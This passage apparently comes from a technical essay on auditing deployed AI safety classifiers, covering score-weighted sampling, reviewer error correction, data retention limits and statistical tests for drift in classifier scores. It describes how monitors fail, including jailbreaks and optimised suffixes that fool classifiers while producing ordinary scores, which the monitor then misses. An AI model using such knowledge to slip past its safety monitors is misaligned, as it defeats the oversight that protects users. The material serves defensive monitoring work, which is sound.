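Bands treat an exchange scoring 0.11 the same as one scoring 0.49. A provider can instead let the chance of selection rise smoothly with the score, as the image-sharing company Pinterest does to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which had run daily for more than a year. It draws each post with a probability proportional to

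views × (risk score + a small constant)

and then weights the results by the inverse of the probability, as above. The views matter because Pinterest wants to know what share of viewing goes to violating posts. A chatbot exchange usually has one viewer, so a provider could leave that factor out.

The small constant gives every item some chance of being sampled, even one that scores 0, like the hateful cartoon in the first section. Pinterest also assigns a typical score, such as the day's median, to posts that have none. Two-stage classifiers would need a similar rule for exchanges that the first stage clears.

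For the same number of labels, weighting by score gave Pinterest a sample with 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as weighting by views alone, depending on the policy. Dobi and colleagues then tested different strengths of score weighting on a simulated population of 300,000 posts. Weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting by the score's fourth power raised the share of violations in the sample to a fifth, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with tiny selection probabilities, and therefore huge weights, dominated every estimate.

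A classifier's own scores can help choose the sample used to audit it without biasing the estimate, provided the selection probabilities are known, none of them is zero, and the sample is weighted to account for them. A bad score does make the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score worse at distinguishing violations from other content, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth while the interval widened by as much as 63%.

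### Dividing the review budget

The provider in the example used half of its 2,000 reviews on a band where it found no harm. To judge whether that was sensible, it has to distinguish between two uses of reviews. Reviews near the threshold show how quickly harm becomes more common as the score rises, which the provider needs to know to choose a threshold. Reviews far below the threshold let it estimate an upper limit on the total harm it could be missing.

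The textbook formula for splitting a sample, Neyman allocation, serves neither purpose directly. It minimises the variance of the estimated total. Stat Trek, a statistics tutorial, gives it as a share for each band proportional to N × σ, the size of the band times the standard deviation of the labels in it. For yes-or-no labels, σ is √(p(1 − p)), so the provider has to guess the rate of harm before it samples. With the rates found above for the two middle bands, the best split of 2,000 reviews depends almost entirely on the guess for the lowest band:

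| Assumed harm rate below 0.1 | Reviews, 0.5 to 0.8 | Reviews, 0.1 to 0.5 | Reviews, below 0.1 | Upper limit below 0.1 if all are harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero | 420 | 1,580 | 0 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 590 | 1,250 | 2,280 a day |
| 1 in 2,000 | 90 | 330 | 1,580 | 1,800 a day |

A provider that plugs in yesterday's result of zero will stop reviewing 95% of its traffic and never find a reason to start again. This brings back the selective labels problem, even though the formula was meant to improve the sample. But a guess as high as 1 in 2,000 leaves only 90 reviews for the near-miss band. If nine of those were harmful, the provider would know only that the band's rate is between about 5% and 18%.

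It seems better to divide the review budget according to what each part is for. The provider could reserve half for the lowest band and keep it from being diverted to other uses, since those reviews will look wasteful on most days. It could use the rest between 0.1 and 0.8, with extra reviews just below the threshold. The split of 400, 600 and 1,000 in the example is roughly this kind of compromise.

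However the provider splits the review budget, the upper limit on unseen harm falls slowly, halving only when the number of harmless reviews doubles. Even if all 2,000 reviews went to the lowest band and all were harmless, the limit would still be 1,425 a day. Pooling a week of 1,000 reviews a day, all harmless, lowers the limit on the daily average to about 407, but a limit of 10 a day would take 285,000 harmless reviews. For harms where a single success would be a disaster, such as serious help with a biological weapon, random sampling alone will never be reassuring enough.

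### When mistakes outnumber the harm

AI labelling makes this many labels affordable. Pinterest uses large language models to label 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Label accuracy then limits the estimate more than the number of labels does.

Suppose reviewers wrongly call 0.1% of harmless items harmful, which would be an excellent record. If 0.1% of all items are harmful, they will raise about as many false alarms as true finds, and the measured rate will be nearly double the true one. Missing harmful items distorts the estimate much less. If reviewers miss 10% of harmful items, the estimate falls by 10%, whether harm is common or rare.

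In the lowest band of the example, reviewers with an error rate of 0.1% would raise one false alarm on average when labelling 1,000 exchanges, which would add 950 exchanges to the daily estimate. Labelling 100,000 exchanges would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't remove this bias. The reviewers would make about 100 such mistakes, each adding 9.5 exchanges, so the estimate would still be about 950 too high.

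If the provider knows how often its reviewers err, it can correct the estimate with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the share of harmless items that reviewers call harmful, and r is the share of harmful items that they catch. If reviewers catch every harmful item but have an f of 1%, the correction lowers the estimate in the near-miss band from 400 a day to 364. In the band below, where the measured rate was also 1%, it lowers the estimate from 450 a day to zero, because all six harmful labels could be mistakes.

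An f of 1% is plausible. Dobi and colleagues compared single human reviewers with a majority vote of three, using posts that policy experts had labelled. The vote reduced false positives by 1.9 percentage points under one policy and 1.3 under another, so a single reviewer's false positive rate must have been at least that high. Expert-labelled test sets may contain more hard cases than ordinary traffic, so the rate on a random sample could be lower.

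The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of f. By the rule of three, showing that f is below 0.1% takes 3,000 harmless items labelled without error. Pinterest normally reports uncorrected figures and applies the formula once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. It measures f and r on a random part of the same sample, because convenient test cases may be easier than what reviewers see in practice. A related technique, correcting an AI judge with a small number of human labels, matters most for tracking changes over time.

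Reviewers called only 46 of the 2,000 allowed exchanges in the example harmful, so an easier remedy is to have an expert reread all 46, which would take a day or two. That would remove most false alarms but wouldn't find any harm among the 1,954 exchanges that reviewers passed, so the expert should also reread a random sample of those. The upper limit for the lowest band also assumes that reviewers recognise all the harm in the exchanges they read. If they catch only 80% of it, the limit rises from 2,850 to about 3,560 a day.

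### Whose judgement counts

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that each exchange has a correct label. But people often disagree about how to label the same text, and training them further doesn't always resolve the disagreement.

Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared how professional moderators, the site's AI-assisted filter and 863 registered users judged the same 10 comments from AOL's news site. There were two comments for each of five categories: violence, doxxing, hate speech, sexual content and personal attacks. One professional judged each comment, and the professionals blocked half of them. The users chose removal in 34% of their decisions. A site that counted harm by the professionals' decisions would therefore report about 50% more than one that counted it by its users' decisions.

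Users agreed with the professionals 54% of the time, barely better than chance given how often each group said yes. They agreed with the AI filter 65% of the time. The professionals and the filter disagreed on four of the 10 comments, including both hate speech comments. Ten comments are too few to say much about any category, and the users saw them without the surrounding conversation, but the gap between the groups is large.

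The users' reasons are more useful than the totals. When users voted to keep a comment, they said 38% of the time that it wasn't toxic and 35% of the time that it was toxic but not bad enough to remove. In the second case, the users and the moderators may have seen the same harm but disagreed about how much harm justifies removal. An audit form with only the question "should we have blocked this?" combines the judgment of harm with the judgment of where the threshold should be. Reviewers should record how harmful the exchange was separately from whether a block would have been right, so that the old labels are still useful if the threshold changes.

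Barnoy fairly argues that professional moderators aren't a neutral standard, since their decisions reflect their employer's interests and fear of risk. An estimate of missed harm still needs a single standard, or a change of reviewers will look like a change in the traffic. Pinterest uses its written policy, as interpreted by its own experts. If a reviewer labels a post a violation when it falls just inside the rules, the company counts that label as an error. When the policy changes, Pinterest can relabel old samples to keep its estimates comparable over time.

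Written policy is probably the right standard for an AI provider too, as long as it describes the harm. Otherwise the provider's reviewers may repeat the mistake of the FAA reviewers, who looked for broken rules instead of danger. How much weight users' views deserve also depends on the subject. Their views are relevant evidence of what counts as an insult, but neither they nor general moderators can provide useful evidence of whether a synthesis route for a toxin would work, so specialists have to supply those labels.

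Where careful reviewers still disagree, the provider can report both counts. If one reviewer finds 40 harmful exchanges among the 400 near misses and another finds 60, the estimate is 400 to 600 a day before allowing for sampling error. Items that reviewers repeatedly dispute usually indicate a gap in the policy, so Pinterest sends them to its policy experts.

### Sampling traffic that the provider can't keep

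All of this requires someone to read unflagged exchanges, but many business customers pay for a promise that no one will read theirs. Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after returning the response.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company doesn't keep the content of API conversations by default. If its automated safety systems flag a session, however, it may keep the text for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention. For consumer accounts, Anthropic may also keep the safety scores of flagged chats for up to seven years. These rules make sense for investigating abuse, but they reproduce selective labels in the archive because only the flagged exchanges survive. A researcher who came back a year later could study false positives in detail but would have almost no data on missed harm.

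Anthropic made an exception for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, it has kept all prompts and outputs of those models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. As of November, the rule covered the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2, and customers needed Anthropic's express permission for zero retention. This makes the kind of audit sample described here possible for the models whose misses would matter most. However, the retained data of customers who use Amazon's or Google's cloud stays with the cloud company, which complicates such an audit in practice.

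OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these logs can include the classifier's outputs as well as the text. Approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs. Microsoft offers a similar exemption to Azure OpenAI customers who don't want it to store their prompts or let its staff read them.

Thirty days is enough for an audit if the provider plans for it. It should draw the sample as traffic arrives, label it within the month, and keep the score, the selection probability and the label after the text is deleted. But if the provider learns in August of a new trick for disguising requests, it can't reread June's sample to see how often the trick had already worked.

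Customers with zero retention are a harder problem because the audit cannot sample their exchanges. Suppose they account for a fifth of the illustrative traffic. The audit then covers only the other 800,000 exchanges, and the rule of three gives no upper bound on harm in the remaining 200,000. Scaling the estimate up by a quarter would assume these customers resemble everyone else. They may be safer, since they include banks and hospitals that passed an approval process, or riskier, if people planning misuse seek out accounts that nobody can read.

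Automated labelling could narrow the gap. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related exchanges while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share the text. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company must report by law.

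A provider could run an automated judge on a random sample of such traffic in the same way and receive only the counts. This would give it an estimate for customers whose traffic it currently cannot see. But the provider could not check the judge's labels against the text, so it would not know the judge's error rates on that traffic. Where harm is rare, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand can double the estimate. The provider could ask a few of these customers to let specialists label a small random sample on the customers' premises and send back only the judge's false-alarm and miss rates.

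## Detecting changes in the distribution of scores

Labelling takes days, and for customers with zero data retention the provider may get no labels at all. Scores are available immediately and cover every exchange. If the number of exchanges just below the threshold jumps, the provider can detect it the same day, before anyone has read them.

Banks use the same shortcut because they may wait a year to find out which new borrowers default. In the meantime, they check whether new borrowers still resemble the people whose records they used to build their scoring models. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) compares several statistics for this check, and most of them can be applied to safety classifiers with little change.

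### What to record

The basic record is a daily count of exchanges in each score band. The provider can also record the share of exchanges it blocks, the share a first stage escalates, and the harm category the classifier assigns. It can store embeddings too, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a classifier computes to represent each text. OpenAI suggests that deployers use its category scores for logging and audit trails. Counts contain no customer text, so a provider could in principle collect them even from customers with zero retention.

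The average score is a poor summary because opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose 3,000 exchanges a day move from the lowest band into the near-miss band, and each score rises by 0.6. That adds 1,800 to the day's total score. Suppose also that the average of the roughly 950,000 low-scoring exchanges falls from 0.020 to 0.018, perhaps because more people are asking for recipes. That subtracts about 1,900, so the overall average hardly changes.

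The provider also needs a fixed baseline. If it compares each week only with the week before, a 2% weekly rise in near misses will never look alarming, even though near misses will nearly triple in a year. Traffic differs between weekdays and weekends, and between term time and holidays, so a Monday in March is best compared with earlier Mondays in term.

### A 75% rise that raises no alarm

Suppose the illustrative provider's traffic changes as follows. These figures are invented, like the original table.

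| Score | Baseline share | New share | Baseline exchanges per day | New exchanges per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 and above (blocked) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| 0.1 to just under 0.5 | 4.5% | 5.2% | 45,000 | 52,000 |
| Below 0.1 | 95% | 94% | 950,000 | 940,000 |

Near misses have risen by 75%. The number of blocks hasn't changed, so a dashboard that counts only blocks would show nothing.

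The banks' usual statistic is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The sum runs over the bands, where q is a band's baseline share and p is its new share. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. Here the terms, from the lowest band up, are 0.0001, 0.0010, 0.0017 and 0, so the index is about 0.003. If the near-miss band gained share only from the lowest band, it would have to grow about elevenfold, to 45,000 exchanges a day, before the index reached 0.1.

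The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares the share of exchanges below each possible score in the two periods. The largest gap between those shares is the KS distance. In this example, 95% of exchanges scored below 0.1 before the change and 94% after it, a gap of 0.01. The gap is only 0.003 at 0.5 and zero at 0.8, so the KS distance at the band edges is 0.01, though individual scores could show a slightly larger gap inside a band. There is no standard limit for the KS distance, but Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, arrived at limits of 0.187 and 0.292 for one classifier on short streams, both far above 0.01.

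Both statistics give little weight to a change that affects only a small share of traffic. That suits a bank interested in its typical customer, but a safety team is looking for changes in a fraction of a percent of its traffic.

The provider could use a KS significance test instead of a fixed limit. With a million exchanges, the test rejects "no change" once the distance reaches about 0.0014, so it would detect this shift. It would also detect almost any other change, including ones too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 customers whose male share goes from 50% to 50.5%. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance is 0.15%, which is strong evidence of a change, but no bank would act on a change that small.

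Testing the number of exchanges that fall in the near-miss band solves most of this problem. If each of m exchanges falls in the band with probability q, the count has a mean of mq and a standard deviation of √(mq(1 − q)). Here the mean is 4,000 and the standard deviation is about 63, so a count of 7,000 is more than 47 standard deviations above the mean.

Real counts vary more than the formula implies because exchanges aren't independent. For example, one user may rephrase the same request 50 times. The provider should therefore calculate the standard deviation from its own past counts. Even if it were 400, the new count would be 7.5 standard deviations above normal. With this much traffic, it also makes sense to require a minimum change, such as a 25% rise, before anyone investigates.

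### Small rises that last

A count test treats each day separately, so it can take a long time to detect a small rise that persists. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries the excess forward. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and for daily counts it works like this:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the day's count, μ is the baseline and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum never falls below zero, and the provider investigates when it passes a limit.

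Suppose near misses normally average 4,000 a day with a standard deviation of 200, and the average then rises to 4,200. A daily alarm set at 4,600, three standard deviations above the baseline, would take 44 days on average to go off. With an allowance of 100, the CUSUM total grows by about 100 a day and passes a limit of 1,000 after about ten days. If daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve, these CUSUM settings produce a false alarm about once every 930 days.

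Leong found a similar advantage in a simulation that mixed harmful-looking scores into ordinary ones. CUSUM could detect the change when 4% of scores were harmful-looking, though it took about 930 exchanges. A KS monitor using the latest 100 scores needed 20% to detect it in at least four out of five streams. However, when Leong switched to more varied harmless traffic, CUSUM raised false alarms in every stream in one run but in only 6.6% of streams in another, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

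### Comparing texts as well as scores

A statistic computed from scores can't detect a new kind of request that the classifier scores like everything else. A kernel test on embeddings can. It first measures the similarity of two exchanges with a function such as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their embeddings and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The test then computes the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²):

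MMD² = average similarity among new exchanges + average similarity among baseline exchanges − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose the baseline exchanges have an average similarity of 0.5 to each other, and that the new ones are near-copies of one jailbreak, with an average similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.4 to the baseline. The result is then 0.9 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.6. To set the alarm limit, the provider can randomly split baseline exchanges into two groups many times, calculate the result for each split, and choose a value that only 5% of those results exceed.

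Leong tried this on 120 streams, and it detected the shift in every one at the first opportunity. The task was easy, though, because the test examined only windows made up entirely of shifted exchanges. On unchanged traffic, it raised false alarms in 0% to 10% of windows, depending on the classifier.

A kernel test doesn't show whether the new exchanges are dangerous. A popular homework assignment could trigger it as easily as a jailbreak. The test also takes a lot of computation, since a million exchanges form about 500 billion pairs. The provider could run it on near misses alone, where a day's 4,000 exchanges form only 8 million pairs, but it would no longer detect unusual requests that score low.

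### The cost of testing every day

If the distribution of scores hasn't changed, a daily test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on one day in 20, on average. Over 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing more categories increases the chance further. With 13 independent harm categories, the provider would have a 49% chance of at least one false alarm each day.

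Checking after every observation causes even more false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied monitors for AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. One monitor ran a z-test at the 5% level after every new observation, measuring how many standard errors the recent average was from the baseline. It raised an alarm in 75% of streams with no change. In 16 of 60 streams with a real change, it raised the alarm before the change happened.

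A provider can split the 5% across its tests. If it plans 30 tests and runs each at 0.17%, the total chance of a false alarm stays below about 5%. But monitoring a live service has no planned end, so the number of tests isn't fixed in advance. A stricter limit on each test also makes a real change take longer to detect. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats this trade-off between false alarms and delay as the central problem of monitoring.

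### Betting against "no change"

With a betting test, the provider can check as often as it likes and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each exchange that near misses have risen from 0.4% of traffic to 0.7%. Every near miss multiplies the gambler's capital by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Every other exchange multiplies it by 99.3/99.6, or about 0.997. If the true share is still 0.4%, the average multiplier is

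0.004 × 1.75 + 0.996 × (0.993/0.996) = 1

so the gambler can't expect to gain. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The provider can therefore raise an alarm at $20 and keep its lifetime risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

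If the share has risen to 0.7%, the capital will typically reach $20 after about 3,250 exchanges, which takes less than five minutes at the example's traffic rate.

More generally, each observation x multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(x − μ), where μ is the baseline average and λ is the stake. The gambler must choose λ before seeing x, but can base it on all earlier observations. Li used this kind of test on the streams where the repeated z-test had failed, and false alarms fell from 75% to 3%.

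During quiet periods, the gambler's capital shrinks because the bet, though fair, usually loses a little. After a day of a million exchanges with no change, the capital would typically be about e⁻⁷⁶⁶ dollars. If near misses then rose to 0.7%, the gambler would need about 20 hours to get back to $1. The provider could restart the bet every morning, but with an alarm at $20 there would again be a 5% chance of a false alarm each day. With an alarm at $1,000, the daily chance is at most 0.1%, and a rise present from the start of the day takes about 7,500 exchanges, or 11 minutes, to detect.

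A betting test can also cover the whole distribution of scores. For each new score, the provider computes a conformal p-value, roughly the share of earlier scores that are at least as unusual. If the order of the exchanges carries no information, these p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The gambler bets against this even spread, and each p-value p multiplies the capital by g(p). For the bet to be fair, g must average 1 between 0 and 1, as *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) explains. The gambler can adapt g to earlier p-values, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains, but must fix g before seeing the next p-value.

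Leong used g(p) = 0.3 × p^(−0.7). A very unusual score with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 7.5, while an ordinary one with a p-value of 0.5 roughly halves it. To avoid the problem of shrinking capital, Leong kept 50 bets running at once and started a new one with each exchange. This method raised false alarms in at most 1% of unchanged streams, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the KS monitor, and it needed no tuning for each classifier. But it missed more real shifts, detecting only 57% to 77% of them on the two larger classifiers.

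These guarantees assume that the order of exchanges carries no information and that the baseline is known. In practice, evening traffic differs from morning traffic, so a betting test can raise an alarm because of the time of day, and the provider has to estimate the baseline. In Leong's simulations of a simpler betting test, the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 0.8% with the true baseline average and from 1% to 4.5% with an average estimated from 500 scores. Leong first found that this simpler test was better than KS at detecting partial shifts, but withdrew the claim after giving both methods the same 500 baseline scores. KS was then faster on average in eight of 12 combinations of classifier and shift.

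### Four classifiers and five kinds of shift

Leong's main experiment tested the KS monitor on four safety classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion, and Google's ShieldGemma has 9 billion.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from one of five shifted collections. These were paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, long texts containing harmful passages, public jailbreaks, and harmful prompts with a suffix that an algorithm had optimised to fool a classifier. There were 800 runs in total, using 20 random seeds and two window sizes.

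The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). Leong counted a run as a success only if the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift triggered no alarm. All 800 shifted streams eventually triggered an alarm, so the 106 failures were due to false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 exchanges.

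The detection delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. DeBERTa's monitor took 28 exchanges to detect paraphrases and 37 to detect optimised suffixes, while ShieldGemma's took 86 for paraphrases and 28 for suffixes. Alarm settings tuned on one classifier may therefore not work as well on another.

These results don't show that the monitor would work on ordinary traffic. Each stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In the illustrative audit, an estimated 1,550 of a million daily exchanges were harmful, based on reviewers' labels, so even if that number doubled, less than 0.2% of traffic would change. One of the five shifts was also easier than intended, because the software cut long texts to 1,000 characters and removed the harmful passage from most of them.

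Leong also cautions that the experiment measures detection of changes in scores, not of losses in accuracy. A change of topic can shift the scores without making the classifier less accurate, and an attack that fools the classifier can produce ordinary scores. In a small test with 22 prompts that had fooled DeBERTa, DeBERTa's own monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs.

Leong had calibrated the alarms on prompts from a single dataset. When the test traffic also included harmless general chat, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. A provider should therefore set its alarm limits using its own traffic, including the seasonal and regional variation it expects.

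### An adaptation that fails silently

After an alarm, a provider would like to adjust the classifier without waiting for labels. Leong tested weighted conformal prediction as a way to do this. Ordinary conformal prediction gives each exchange a set of plausible labels, which can be "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. It uses labelled calibration examples so that the set contains the true label a chosen share of the time, here 90%. If the set doesn't contain exactly one label, the system abstains, and the provider could send the exchange to a reviewer.

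The 90% figure holds only while new traffic resembles the calibration examples. The weighted version is meant to restore that figure when traffic changes, by giving more weight to calibration examples that look like the new traffic. The weights come from a small model trained to distinguish the calibration embeddings from the new ones.

For three of the four classifiers, the small model could separate old exchanges from new ones perfectly because it had 768 or more numbers per exchange and only a few hundred exchanges. It therefore classified every calibration example as completely unlike the new traffic and gave them all the same minimum weight. Because the weights were equal, the reweighting changed almost nothing, and the software reported no error.

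The method worked well only for DeBERTa. After the shift to paraphrases, DeBERTa's sets contained the true label 39.5% of the time without reweighting and 78.5% with it. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers helped two of the other classifiers on public jailbreaks, raising the figure from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the method failed again.

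I wouldn't treat these recoveries as estimates of performance on live traffic, because every calibration example was harmless and every example after the shift was harmful. But the failure is easy to check for. If nearly all the weights are equal after an alarm, the method has not adapted.

### When the mix of labels changes

Sometimes each exchange looks ordinary but the mix of exchanges changes. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to label a news story by topic. Each stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 in which some topics were up to 100 times as common as others.

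Monitors based on the model's confidence or on embeddings detected 0% or 1% of these shifts. The stories were of the same kinds as before, and the model was just as confident about them. A chi-squared test on the predicted labels detected 95% of the shifts with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 99% with a 4-billion-parameter one, after about 36 items. When only half of the later items came from the shifted mix, the test still detected 80% and 86%, respectively.

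The test compares the observed and expected count of each label:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Dividing by the expected count gives rare labels more influence. With score bands as the labels, the illustrative shift gives a χ² of about 3,440, far above the usual 5% limit of 7.8 for four bands. The near-miss band contributes about two thirds of that total. But if the labels were only "blocked" and "allowed", χ² would be zero, because the number of blocks didn't change. A provider using this test should apply it to score bands or harm categories.

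The models in the experiment weren't safety classifiers, and the test raised false alarms on 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, above the 5% Saeed and colleagues had aimed for. The shift didn't reduce the models' accuracy, so a change in the label mix is a reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the classifier has become worse.

### Why did the scores move?

A provider whose near misses have risen by 75% needs to know whether the cause is new users, new misuse, a changed model or a changed classifier. Stability statistics can't distinguish between these causes. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lender that enters a market and checks everyone's credit record as part of a marketing campaign. Each person then has one more enquiry on file and looks riskier to other lenders, although nobody's finances have changed.

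Three checks separate most of the possibilities. The table shows what each cause would do if it acted alone.

| Cause | Scores of saved exchanges | Scores of new answers to saved prompts | Near-miss rate among existing customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed classifier | Change | Change | Usually changes |
| Changed model | Stay the same | Change | Usually changes |
| New users | Stay the same | Stay the same | Stays the same |
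| New misuse by existing customers | Stay the same | Stay the same | Rises |

The classifier is the best place to start because it is easy to check. The provider keeps a frozen test set of exchanges and rescores it every day. Since the text never changes, any change in the scores beyond normal variation must come from the classifier or the software around it. If the classifier normally returns identical scores for identical text, a single difference is enough to show that one of them has changed.

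Updating a classifier can change its scores substantially even when the texts stay the same. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored a public collection of prompts with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). When researchers first scored the collection, before September 2020, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic. With the updated classifier, 11,676 did, a fall of 46%. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that anyone maintaining a benchmark keep a control set and rescore it whenever they add a model.

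The meaning of a score can also change when a company improves its classifier. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI says it calibrated the new model's scores to reflect the likelihood of a violation.

Li tested a monitor that repeatedly rescored items from a frozen set of 200 human-rated answers and used a betting test to check whether the gap between the AI judge's scores and the human ratings had changed. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. It never attributed the change to the system that the judge was grading, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the alarm for that system responded only to falling grades.

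A frozen set can mislead if it is too small or rescored too rarely. Li also simulated a harsher judge with the set cut to 50 answers and rescored a quarter as often. In 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, the alarm on live traffic went off well before the frozen set revealed the change, and the monitor misidentified the cause. A provider should therefore wait for the frozen set's result before acting on an alarm.

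The set should include many exchanges near the threshold, in every language and harm category that matters. If the provider has to delete customer text after 30 days, it can use synthetic or public prompts. When the set shows that the classifier has changed, the provider also has to discard its old estimates of harm in each band, such as the illustrative audit's 10% for near misses, because the changed classifier may put different exchanges in each band.

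If the classifier hasn't changed, the model may have. To check, the provider can send saved prompts to the current model and score several answers to each, since answers vary. This extra run may be unnecessary if the classifier also scores the prompt alone, as Cunningham and colleagues' classifier does. If prompt scores are steady while response scores rise, the model is probably answering differently. Xie notes that search results, tools and refusal rules can also change. A provider can rule these out by running the saved prompts with and without them.

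To check whether new users caused the increase, the provider compares near-miss rates within groups, such as existing and new customers. Suppose a chemistry tutoring service joins and sends 50,000 exchanges a day, of which 3,200 (6.4%) are near misses. If the other 950,000 exchanges still have a near-miss rate of 0.4%, they contribute 3,800, so the total is 7,000 and the new customer accounts for the entire increase.

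Near misses from new customers aren't necessarily harmless, since people planning misuse can also open accounts. A higher rate among existing customers could come from a news event that prompts many people to ask about nerve agents. Embeddings can show whether the extra near misses are copies of one prompt or a broad mix of questions, but someone still has to read them.

Before the rise, about 400 of the illustrative provider's 4,000 daily near misses were harmful. If the 3,000 extra near misses are all students' questions, the number is still about 400, but if they all come from a new jailbreak, it is about 3,400.

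## Detecting a rise in missed harm from few labels

In the previous section's example, a 75% rise in near misses could mean 400 harmful near misses a day or 3,400, and the provider can't tell which from the scores. To show that more harm is getting through, it needs enough labels on allowed exchanges to distinguish a real rise from chance.

### Tracking the rate of missed harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that ignores changes in the data unless they make a model perform worse. A provider could use it to track the share of allowed exchanges that reviewers label harmful. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is

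current rate ≤ baseline rate + tolerance

where the tolerance is the largest increase the provider is willing to ignore. The provider doesn't know either rate exactly. Before monitoring starts, it labels a random sample of allowed exchanges and calculates an upper confidence bound on the baseline rate. As new labels arrive, it keeps recalculating a lower confidence bound on the current rate. It raises an alarm when

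lower bound on current rate > upper bound on baseline rate + tolerance

The running lower bound is looser than an ordinary confidence bound, so it probably stays below the true rate no matter how often the provider checks. If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

Suppose reviewers find 20 harmful exchanges in a baseline sample of 20,000, a rate of 0.1%. (The figures in this and the other examples below are invented.) The upper bound on the baseline rate is about 0.154%. With a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points, an alarm requires the lower bound on the new rate to exceed 0.204%. The provider meant to ignore only rises to 0.15%, but because the baseline is uncertain, even a doubling to 0.2% would probably never trigger an alarm.

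Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on a model that reads handwritten digits. They distorted the images in several ways, but only shifting the digit's position consistently triggered an alarm, though to a human eye it was arguably the mildest distortion. When they added fog to photographs for another model, only the heaviest of three levels consistently did enough damage to trigger an alarm.

If the rate can drift, the test tracks the average rate since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly to a late rise. If the rate is 0.1% for 200 days and then doubles, the average takes another 200 days to reach 0.15%. To avoid this delay, the provider can start a new test every day and act on the first alarm from any of them. If each test has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 days.

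### Correcting an AI judge's average error

An AI judge can label far more exchanges than people can, but its labels may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. The judge labels a large random sample, people label a small one, and the small sample shows how far the judge's rate is off on average:

corrected rate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

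The first sum runs over the N exchanges that only the judge labelled, and the second over the n exchanges that people also labelled. The judge's label f and the human label y are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

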